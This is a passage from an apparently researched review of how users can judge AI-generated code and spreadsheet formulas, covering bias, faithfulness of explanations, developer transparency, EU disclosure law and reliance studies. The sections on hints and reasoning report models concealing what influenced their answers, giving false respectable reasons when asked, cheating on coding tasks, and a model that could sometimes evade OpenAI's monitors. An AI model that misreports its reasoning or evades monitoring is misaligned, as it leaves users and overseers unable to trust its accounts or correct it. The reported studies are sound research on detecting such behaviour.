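Rabbi and colleagues built a system that reduces bias in generated code without using test results. One agent reads the task and lists which attributes the decision requires and which it must not use. Other agents check the code against this list and rewrite it. With GPT-3.5, the system reduced bias by 65.1% compared with a single agent. The code also made better use of the relevant attributes, so reducing bias did not make it worse at the task.

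Bui and colleagues likewise found that a general request for unbiased code did little. The most effective of their four prompts explicitly prohibited the use of protected attributes and asked the model to think step by step. For the firm, the simplest precaution is to leave sex out of the records it passes to the function. `offer_credit` then can't use sex directly, but it could still use proxies for it.

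### Does reasoning reduce bias?

*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open models with and without written reasoning on the FairCoder tasks. Reasoning reduced the average share of biased programs from 64% to 40%.

Much of that fall may have come from worse code. The researchers graded quality with PyLint, a tool that inspects Python code without running it. Only four of the nine models wrote worse code when they reasoned, and the same four had the largest falls in bias:

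| Models | Biased without reasoning | Biased with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Four whose code quality fell | 68% | 21% |
| Five whose code quality held up or improved | 61% | 56% |

The bias check looked for rules that add or subtract points for a protected attribute, so it would count an unfinished function with no such rules as unbiased. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models focused on fairness and wrote worse code as a result, but broken programs could also explain part of the improvement in measured bias.

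Models sometimes wrote biased code even after reasoning that they should be fair. One model wrote that it should be careful not to disadvantage any group, then wrote code that gave an extra point to applicants who were male or from a minority. Sun and colleagues reduced bias by a further 84% on average by detecting biased reasoning and rewriting it before the model wrote the code. Their detector requires extra training of the model, so companies that build coding tools can use it, but most users can't.

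### Favoured languages and providers

Researchers measure a model's preferences by giving it many tasks that several tools could handle and counting how often it picks each tool. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models projects that need very fast code, for which programmers normally choose a language such as C, C++ or Rust. In 23 of 40 combinations of model and project, the model still used Python most often.

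Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, studied which companies' services models build into programs. They analysed 20,026 responses from seven models and measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If *s* is each provider's share of the programs and *n* is the number of providers, the standard form is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2*n*)

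The index is 0 when all providers have equal shares of the programs. If one of five providers has 80% and the others have 5% each, it is 0.6. For speech recognition, the index averaged 0.91 across the seven models, and more than 78% of the programs used Google's service. The models favoured Google and Amazon in most of the scenarios.

A high index shows concentration, but not that the choice was bad. Google's speech service might be the best available, or the one most human programmers would pick. The evidence of bias is stronger when the user has already chosen a different service. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) reports that the models in the provider study favoured certain services even when the user had specified another. A firm that pays for Microsoft's service and receives code for Google's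 has to open a new account or rewrite the code.

Counting choices also can't measure how much a preference harms the result. In the language study, the case against Python is based on the needs of the projects. To measure the harm, researchers would have to build the same project in Python and in Rust, then compare speed, cost and faults. Python's slowness would hardly matter for a function that adds up invoices, and Python might be the only language the firm's staff can read.

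### Politically sensitive words

Researchers can also use a paired test on the request, changing one detail that should not affect the code. In November 2025 the security software company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words in a prompt changed the security of code written by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This would be an unusual form of bias, in which the program might treat all its users alike, but the people who asked for it would get less secure software because of who they were or what they mentioned.

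A model's output can change whenever a prompt is repeated or reworded, so a convincing test of this result would repeat each prompt many times, include neutral words that are equally unusual in a coding request, and run the same prompts on other models. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in drawing attention to insecure code, so a replication by researchers without that interest would make the finding much stronger.

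### Can a fairness toolkit check a formula?

Thorne suggests using fairness software and bias audits for formulas. The studies of social bias described here all used program code, so the argument for this suggestion is based on how such tools work.

A fairness toolkit typically compares decisions across groups. Suppose a generated formula approves credit for 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women. The women's approval rate is 70% of the men's. Chen and colleagues cite a US guideline from 1978, the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 80% as a sign of possible indirect discrimination. This check can detect the effect of a proxy, which the paired test can't, but the firm must know each customer's sex. It would also have to check whether the women and men had similar payment records before attributing the gap to the formula.

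The user can run the paired test without a toolkit by copying the sheet, swapping "male" and "female" in one column, and looking for decisions that change.

A language model could do part of an audit. Basha and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro definitions and examples of bias and asked it to examine Python code that two of the researchers had labelled. It found 95.7% of the biased cases, and 84.0% of its warnings were correct. The best open model, qwen3-coder, found 80.2%, and 68.6% of its warnings were correct. The researchers refined the instructions over five versions using Gemini, so results may be worse with other models or on spreadsheet formulas.

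How often to audit depends on how the firm uses the model. A formula that passes an audit and stays unchanged needs another check only if the data or the formula's purpose changes. If the firm asks for a new formula every month, it has to check each one.

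## What can a user learn about how an output was made?

Tests, confidence scores and bias audits tell a user whether to accept an output, but not how it came about. A user may also want to know which instruction shaped a formula, where a fact came from, or what data the developer trained the model on. This information comes in four layers:

| Layer | In the invoice example | What researchers can measure |
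|---|---|---|
| The artefact | The formula in the cell | Whether a reader can predict its results |
| The explanation | The model's description of the formula | Whether the description is accurate |
| The record | Reasoning text, links to sources, notes on which cells a model filled in | Whether the record is true and complete |
| The documentation | The developer's account of the model and its training data | How much the developer discloses |

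In Thorne's terms, the artefact and the explanation provide explainability, while the record and the documentation provide visibility.

The formula is the most dependable layer because it is what runs. A user can read everything that determines the total, including the `>=`. If the model had typed the number 600 into the cell instead, the user could not see how it was calculated. Researchers can test how readable an artefact is by asking people to predict its result for a new input. Someone who thinks the faulty formula leaves out an invoice at exactly 30 days has misread it. Larger artefacts are harder to read. If a model has changed several hundred cells in a workbook, few people would read every formula, and most would turn to the model's explanation.

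### Does the explanation match the formula?

An explanation can repeat the request's wording, "more than 30 days late", even when the formula has `>=30`. A user can catch this by applying the explanation by hand and comparing the results. For the original five invoices, the explanation leads to 600, but the formula returns 800. The user can also paste the formula into a new chat, without the request, and ask what it does. The model then has no request to copy, although it may still misread the formula.

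Early models often explained code wrongly. *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026) cites one of the first evaluations, in which 67.2% of the explanations by OpenAI's Codex were correct. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) grades nine models on questions that call for a written explanation, and the results varied widely. At least one model earned the top grade, for correct and concise answers, more than 80% of the time. Some of its other answers were inaccurate or unclear, and the paper notes that students usually can't test an explanation as they could test code.

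Readers' opinions are a weaker measure. In *Explaining GitHub Actions Failures with Large Language Models* (2025), developers rated generated explanations of why an automated build or test had failed. In more than 80% of the ratings, they agreed that the explanations were accurate and logical. But *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) cites research in which readers sometimes preferred generated answers to programming questions because they were well written, even though the answers often contained errors. A high rating may therefore reflect good prose, and it doesn't show whether the explanation helped anyone make a better decision.

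An explanation can also describe the formula correctly but give a false reason for it. Suppose the explanation for `>=30` is that customers have 30 days to pay. The user can see `>=30` in the cell but can't tell from it whether payment terms influenced the model's output. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output, and researchers need an experiment to test that.

### Planting a hint

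The usual experiment adds something to the prompt that might change the answer. For the invoice formula, it could go like this:

1. Ask for the formula. The model writes `>30`.
2. Ask again, but mention that a colleague's version used `>=30`.
3. If the model now writes `>=30`, the hint has probably changed its answer.
4. Check whether the explanation mentions the colleague's version.

Researchers repeat this many times and count only the cases where the answer changed to match the hint:

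faithfulness rate = changed answers whose explanation acknowledges the hint / all changed answers

Anthropic ran a well-known version of the test in 2025, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The paper used multiple-choice questions, where a changed answer is easy to detect, and examined the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports its results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but acknowledged them in fewer than 2% of cases.

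Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and six times with different hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint only reordered the options. The other five added text and changed the answer in 10,276 of 29,880 runs, or 34%. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the runs where the answer changed, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

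| Hint | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A hidden label gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two hints with the lowest rates are also the most similar to what people write in ordinary office work. If a user mentions last month's formula or what the finance director thinks, this may influence the new formula without any sign of it in the reasoning.

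Some of the changes were probably chance, since models can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. A chance switch to the hinted answer would count as influence that the reasoning left out. Reordering the options added no text, yet 186 answers still changed to the target. If 186 of the 650 changes in the table's first row were also chance, the reasoning would have acknowledged the hint in about half of the rest:

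(0.355 × 650) / (650 − 186) = 0.50

The choice of judge matters even more. Young also used a keyword search, with three other models to settle unclear cases. The search counted any mention of the hint, while Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether the reasoning depended on it. For the professor's opinion, the rate was 97.3% by keyword search and 53.9% by Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by keyword search and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4.

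Faithfulness rates from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

These rates also apply to the reasoning text, but many users read only the answer. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in 28.6%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select one option, so answers that gave only a letter would produce the same gap.

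### Incomplete but informative

Under the hint test, reasoning counts as unfaithful if it omits the hint, even when everything it includes is true. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses experiments with three small models to argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the invoice example, the reasoning might go through the columns, exclude the disputed invoices and settle on "30 days or more" without mentioning the colleague's version. That account would be incomplete, but a reader could still find the wrong threshold in it.

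This reply works only if the reasoning text affects the answer, rather than just explaining a decision already made, and there is good evidence that it does. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models normally included the expected item, such as Albert Einstein in that list, more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the reasoning text, written as if by the model, that gave a reason to avoid Einstein. The expected items then appeared in only 7% to 44% of the lists, depending on the model and the reason.

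OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how much a reader can learn from incomplete reasoning. In 13 evaluations, one model acted as a monitor and tried to detect something about another model's behaviour, such as whether it had used a hint or cheated on a coding task. The score used in OpenAI's charts multiplies two rates:

score = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

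A monitor that detects 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest attempts scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only the actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. According to Young, however, Anthropic found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length alone is not a reason to believe an explanation.

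This advantage may not hold for the next generation of models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information. The model could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, though mostly in tests that instructed it to try, which are very different from an ordinary request for a formula.

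A more immediate problem is that people who use closed models through a chat window can't inspect the full reasoning text. Hao and colleagues left these models out because the developers don't make that text public.

### Can a prompt provide visibility?

Thorne suggests that a user can obtain some visibility by asking for it in the prompt. Hao and colleagues tested something close to this by asking the models why they had left Einstein, or another expected item, off the list. They used two kinds of inserted reason: a plausible one, such as Einstein's name being misused by pseudoscientific groups, and an extreme one, hatred of humans. These are the shares of replies that gave the inserted reason:

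| Model | Plausible reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

The models usually gave a different, respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. A user could not have known that this was not the real reason.

Some of these figures may be too low. The paper describes asking the question in all 30,000 altered runs, even though DeepSeek-R1 still named the expected item in 43.6% of the runs with a plausible reason. In those runs, it makes no sense to ask why the model omitted the item. If they all counted as failures to disclose, DeepSeek-R1's rate among the runs where it did omit the item would be 35.3 / 56.4, or about 63%. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%. The inserted sentences are also artificial, and a model may have learned in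 training not to repeat hateful text.

OpenAI's study also included follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used the hint in a meaningful way. Asking these questions helped the monitor, but less so when it saw only the model's new answer without the new reasoning. OpenAI concludes that models are "not forthcoming in their answers to the user", and many users see only those answers.

A prompt can still produce useful information if the user can check the reply. If the reply lists the conditions in the formula, the user can compare each one with the cell. If it includes a statement that blanks were treated as undisputed, the user can decide whether that is right without knowing why the model did it. Because these replies explain the formula, they provide explainability but not visibility.

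The user cannot check a reply about the model's architecture or training data in this way. Thorne's paper quotes ChatGPT-4 as the source for its statement that the contents of the model's training data are a "proprietary secret", which is believable only because OpenAI had refused to release the details. Thorne's suggestion is therefore sound only for questions about the artefact, not the system behind it.

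A log is better evidence than a model's report about itself, because ordinary software writes it as events happen. It can list the model version, the files an agent opened and the commands it ran. For example, it would show that an agent never opened the sheet with the payment terms, even if the agent's explanation referred to them. The log would not record the agent's reason for choosing `>=`. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) write in *From Preventive to Reactive* that coding assistants currently don't let developers see how an agent makes its decisions or what security-related choices it makes.

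### Sources and machine-written code

In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 93% of respondents called source attribution in AI answers at least somewhat important. The survey did not measure whether the sources that models cite support their answers.

To find that out, somebody has to open each source and compare it with the statement it accompanies. Suppose a reply about the invoice formula makes four statements:

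| Statement | Source given | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| SUMIFS adds the cells that meet every condition | Microsoft's help page | Yes |
| `<>` excludes a value | Microsoft's help page | Yes |
| Invoices count as overdue from day 30 | A page on payment terms that doesn't mention this | No |
| Blank cells count as undisputed | None | – |

Two of the three citations support their statements, so citation precision is 67%. Two of the four statements have support, so coverage is 50%. Both figures are necessary because a model could raise its precision by citing only the obvious statements.

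The formula could be wrong even if every citation were perfect. Microsoft's page can confirm how SUMIFS works, but only the request shows that the threshold should be "more than 30". Citations are most useful for facts from outside the conversation, such as a tax rate or how a function handles dates.

A record of which parts a model wrote would help users decide what to check. The version-control program git stores a name with each change, but code that a developer pastes from a chat window appears under the developer's name unless somebody adds a note. Researchers could measure how complete such notes are by having developers work with a model while software records the origin of each line, then comparing the notes with that record. Lines with mixed authorship would be harder to count, since a person might make a generated formula correct by changing only `>=` to `>`, leaving almost all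 the text as the model wrote it.

### What developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the size of their training data, where it came from and how much energy training used. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, gave 13 companies an average of 41 out of 100:

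| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 58 in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31. The researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several stricter, so part of the fall comes from the new scoring, but part of it is real. Even AI21 Labs, which was among the top scorers, did not publish the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2025, though it had in 2024.

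A company can publish its model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and still get a low transparency score. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can download their models. The weights let people run and test a model but don't include a list of its training data. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

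The most important gap for technical work is that, according to Wan and colleagues, no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the benchmarks used to evaluate its models. Without that information, a buyer can't tell how much of a high coding score comes from memorised answers. Memorisation was one of the reasons OpenAI abandoned the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

Long documents can still contain little information about training data. The GPT-6 Astra system card reports many safety tests, but its section on data and training describes the data in one sentence, as "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information.

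The index measures how much companies disclose, not how well their models work. It gives one point each for disclosing energy use and the sources of training data, though a spreadsheet user may not care about either.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which include the models behind the main chatbots and coding assistants. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text of the law, which entitles different people to different information:

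| What the provider must prepare | Who must be able to see it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including training, testing and evaluation results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information about the model's capabilities and limitations | Companies that plan to build the model into their own AI systems |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | The article doesn't require publication |
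| A summary of the content used for training | Everyone |

The evaluation results and the account of limitations would best help a user judge reliability, but the article doesn't require providers to publish either. It also exempts many open-source models from those two duties, unless they pose what the law calls systemic risks.

The public summary is meant to help copyright holders find out what kinds of content a provider used, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Pinsent Masons says providers must list the websites from which they took the most data. They don't have to identify individual works, so a programmer can't use the summary to find out whether a provider trained a model on a particular piece of code.

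Providers were slow to start publishing the required summaries of training content. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers have until August 2027 for older ones. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft, and scored each on up to 242 points. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33.3% and 24.5%. Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

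The AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty on August 2, 2026. That month, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab covered summaries from several large developers, including Google, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, but described them as very hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, the lab now counts 80 summaries and still finds many vague or incomplete.

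Some of the vagueness comes from the official template. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, notes that xAI put its model in the largest size band for text, images, audio and video. The bands are so broad that very different models often fall into the same one. California has a similar law, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic were also general.

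For the firm with the invoices, the most practical part of a European summary may be the section on user data, where the provider states whether it trained the model on data from its users. The firm would want to know this before pasting its customers' records into a prompt.

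## Do users accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones?

Explanations, records and documentation are useful only if they help people make better decisions about outputs. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know how often people accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones.

Users under-rely on a model when they accept few of its correct outputs, and over-rely on it when they accept many of its wrong ones. A user who decided by coin toss would accept about half of each.

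Suppose an accountant reviews 100 generated formulas, 80 of them correct, without help and then with two different aids. The numbers are invented:

| Help | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas accepted | Acceptance rate | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 of 80 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 76% | 72% |
| An explanation of each formula | 76 of 80 (95%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 94% | 78% |
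| A test to confirm for each formula | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 76% | 88% |

The accountant accepts 76 formulas both without help and with the tests, so the acceptance rate doesn't show that the tests cut the number of wrong formulas accepted from 12 to four. The share of right decisions can also mislead. Explanations raise it from 72% to 78% even though the accountant accepts six more wrong formulas, because most formulas are correct and the accountant now accepts nearly every formula. Accepting all 100 without reading them would be the right decision 80% of the time.

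To measure how often users accept right outputs and reject wrong ones, researchers have to know which outputs are correct and show people some of each. Several experiments use only faulty code, which can show whether people catch errors but not whether they would also reject good code. Researchers also need errors to be more common than they may be in real work. If 5% of outputs were wrong, 400 decisions would include only 20 wrong outputs, and the margin of error on the share of wrong outputs accepted could be 22 percentage points. But participants who see many planted errors may check more carefully than they would at work.

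Users also edit outputs instead of simply accepting or rejecting them, so many experiments grade the finished work rather than count decisions.

### Confidence in insecure code

In an early experiment of this kind, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, studied 47 people, most of them students. They gave 33 an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex and the other 14 no assistant, though everyone could search the web. These are the shares of fully secure answers on the five tasks that counted:

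| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

On the folder task, one participant told the assistant not to open files outside `/safedir`. The assistant returned code that checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`, and the participant accepted it. A path such as `/safedir/../other` passes that check but leads outside the folder.

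On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the assistant group, those who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more. On the folder task, they rated their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 among those whose answers were secure. This doesn't prove that trust caused the mistakes, because people who know more about security may both trust the assistant less and write better code. On the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs, while those without it copied 25%.

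The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's headline suggests. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant, but the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The group without the assistant also had only 14 people, so each person counts for seven percentage points. According to the paper's text, 7% of that group (one person) wrote database code that an attacker could exploit by typing commands into a form, but its results table gives 21% (three people). If the table is correct, the difference from the assistant group's 36% would no longer be statistically significant.

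A larger and newer experiment did not find that AI made code less secure. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, recruited 159 developers through the freelancing site Upwork and split them equally between no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini and the paid version. The developers, all instructed to pay attention to security, wrote the part of a web application that lets users register, log in and manage a list of links. The researchers gave each working solution one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided.

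| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working solutions | 47 of 53 | 41 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average security score (0 to 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Solutions that stored passwords insecurely | 40.4% | 17.1% | 20% |
| Developers' own rating of their security (1 to 7) | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Trust in Gemini in general (1 to 7) | – | 4.85 | 4.76 |
| Trust in Gemini to write secure code (1 to 7) | – | 4.20 | 4.06 |

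Scores were slightly higher with Gemini, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The comparison leaves out solutions that did not work, which removes nearly a quarter of the free group. Better models may explain why the results differ from those of Perry and colleagues, but the tasks and participants also differed.

Developers in all three groups thought well of the security of their own code, although the average solution avoided only about two of the five weaknesses. Those who worked without AI were nearly as confident as the others, so Gemini can't be the main cause of this overconfidence.

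The trust ratings can't show whether the developers trusted Gemini too much, because a rating of 4.2 out of 7 has no equivalent on the security scale. The developers reported adopting about 57% of Gemini's suggestions, but that figure doesn't separate good suggestions from bad ones. Their written answers also show that trust and checking are only loosely connected. Forty-one developers said they trusted Gemini's suggestions because they could check them, and 24 said they checked the suggestions because they did not trust them.

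Users may also fail to check outputs more carefully where mistakes matter most. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them complete security-related tasks with Gemini. The engineers placed similar trust in routine code and security-critical code, so in Lee and See's terms their trust had poor resolution. None of them mentioned security in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant dangers in the interview.

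In a 2025 METR trial, developers believed AI had sped up their work when it had slowed them down. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025. In 2026 METR reported that AI was probably speeding developers up more than before, but that the new data were unreliable because many developers were reluctant to work without it. The first trial is still a reason to doubt users' impressions that an assistant saves them time, since they can be wrong even about their own work.

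### Does an AI label change the decision?

In the survey of 239 practitioners, many reviewers said they demanded more evidence for AI-written changes than for human ones. Experiments that label identical code as AI-written or human-written can test whether the label itself causes this.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, asked 385 participants to review a code change and accept or reject a proposed revision to it. They varied whether the revision was correct, whether it was labelled as written by a human or an AI, and whether the code was simple or complex. This design covers both kinds of mistake, which the researchers call over-compliance (accepting an incorrect revision) and under-compliance (rejecting a correct one).

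The labels had no statistically supported effect on reviewers' decisions, but complexity did, with reviewers accepting incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Someone who reliably catches errors in short formulas therefore may not do as well with a workbook of linked sheets, where models also make more mistakes.

An experiment at Microsoft also found no effect of an AI label, though it measured opinions rather than decisions. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 engineers review the same four pieces of code. They randomly varied whether the message with each piece disclosed that its author had used AI, and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer.

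Disclosing AI use changed code authors' rated competence by only −0.07 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its author was junior. The author's seniority did not affect how many comments engineers left, so lower ratings did not lead to more visible checking.

Some engineers may have missed the AI label. Of 238 pieces of written feedback on labeled code, 28 mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on unlabeled code. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI, since 97.8% used it to generate code. Butler and colleagues cite a study at a large Chinese technology company where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The lower ratings came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves, so the gap may shrink as more reviewers adopt it.

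Older evidence points the other way. *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarises an experiment from before large language models in which 37 students accepted fewer changes when the label named a machine as the author. The effect was small, and the supposed author was an automated repair tool working alone. The message in the Microsoft experiment presented AI as a tool that a human author had used, so a person was still responsible for the code.

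Knowing that AI wrote the code can change how people check it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, mostly students, three Java programs with faults in the parts that GitHub Copilot had written. The researchers told half of them that Copilot had written the code, and 11 of the other 14 said afterwards that they had not realised it.

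Participants who knew about Copilot fixed 57.7% of the faults, compared with 44.6% for the rest. They did better on eight of the 12 faults, equally well on three and worse on one. Eye tracking showed that their gaze rested on the text for 254 seconds per task, 23% longer than the 207 seconds in the other group. They also reported more effort and tended to trace more often how one part of the program used another.

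All the generated code was faulty, so extra suspicion could only help, and the experiment can't show whether the same warning would lead people to waste time on correct code or damage it. The task also differed from Singh and colleagues'. Participants had up to 20 minutes to find and repair the faults in each program, and a warning may help with a long search without affecting a decision to accept or reject one revision.

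### Do explanations help?

An explanation should ideally make people more willing to accept correct outputs and less willing to accept wrong ones. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues asked people to think aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions, and noted which features of the replies influenced them. They then tested those features in a controlled experiment with 308 participants. Adding an explanation increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, as in the second row of the accountant's table.

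Comments in code may have a similar effect. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) compared programmers' submissions with the model's JavaScript code to measure how much of it they adopted. They adopted more when the code contained comments, whatever their expertise. Measuring similarity is more objective than asking people what they adopted, but it doesn't show whether they adopted the right parts. A programmer who corrected `>=` in the invoice function and one who left it alone would have almost the same similarity score.

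Twelve participants in Jost and colleagues' study said they trusted Gemini's suggestions because the explanations were informative. This is a good reason to trust a suggestion only if explanations of wrong code are noticeably worse than explanations of correct code.

Explanations also take time to read. If they make users more likely to accept both right and wrong outputs, users may spend longer on each output and still accept more wrong ones.

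### Highlighting doubtful code

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of choosing which parts of an output to highlight. Thirty programmers each corrected three short Python programs written by Codex, with a limit of ten minutes per program. One program had no highlights, one had highlights on the tokens to which Codex had given the lowest probabilities, and one had highlights on the tokens that people were most likely to change.

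The researchers had six other programmers correct each program beforehand to find the tokens that people were likely to change. In one program, Codex had written 1 where the code needed −1. The highlights based on these corrections marked the faulty expression, while those based on probability marked the function's name, which was uncertain only because many names would have worked equally well.

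| | No highlights | Low probability | Likely to need changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per program | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Other tokens that programmers changed | 20.7% | 19.1% | 12.9% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no benefit over no highlighting, which fits the evidence that token probabilities are a poor guide to errors. Highlights based on earlier corrections saved programmers about a minute compared with the low-probability highlights, a statistically significant difference. They also led programmers to concentrate their edits on the marked tokens. More tests passed with these highlights, but the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

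The time limit probably hid part of the benefit. In the other two conditions, 70% of attempts reached it, compared with 44% when the highlights marked likely corrections. But those highlights drew on corrections that six people had already made to the same code, which a real tool would not have for a new program. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a general model on records of programmers' edits, though its predictions would be less accurate.

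Highlights may also make the rest of the code look correct. In one task, programmers who changed only the tokens marked as likely to need correction could pass every test and still leave an error in an unusual case. Three of the nine programmers who had these highlights left the error in, as did two of the 11 who had none. The three submitted their code after an average of 6.8 minutes, and the two after 7.5. These groups are far too small to show that the highlights caused over-reliance, but a larger study should test for it.

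All the programs contained errors, so the experiment can't show how often highlights would lead people to change correct code. A tool that always marked something, even in a correct formula, would waste its users' time and perhaps lead them to introduce mistakes.

### Sources, contradictions and warnings

People in Kim and colleagues' experiment also relied less on incorrect answers when the replies cited sources or the explanations contradicted themselves. The researchers recommend providing accurate and relevant sources and highlighting inconsistencies, but advise developers to test such features with users first.

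These results come from factual questions, which a source can often settle, unlike the question of what a user wanted a formula to do. Sources can also raise trust without being checked. Four participants in Jost and colleagues' study gave Gemini's references as a reason for trusting it. The time sources add depends on how people use the links, since opening each source and comparing it with the reply takes much longer than noticing the link.

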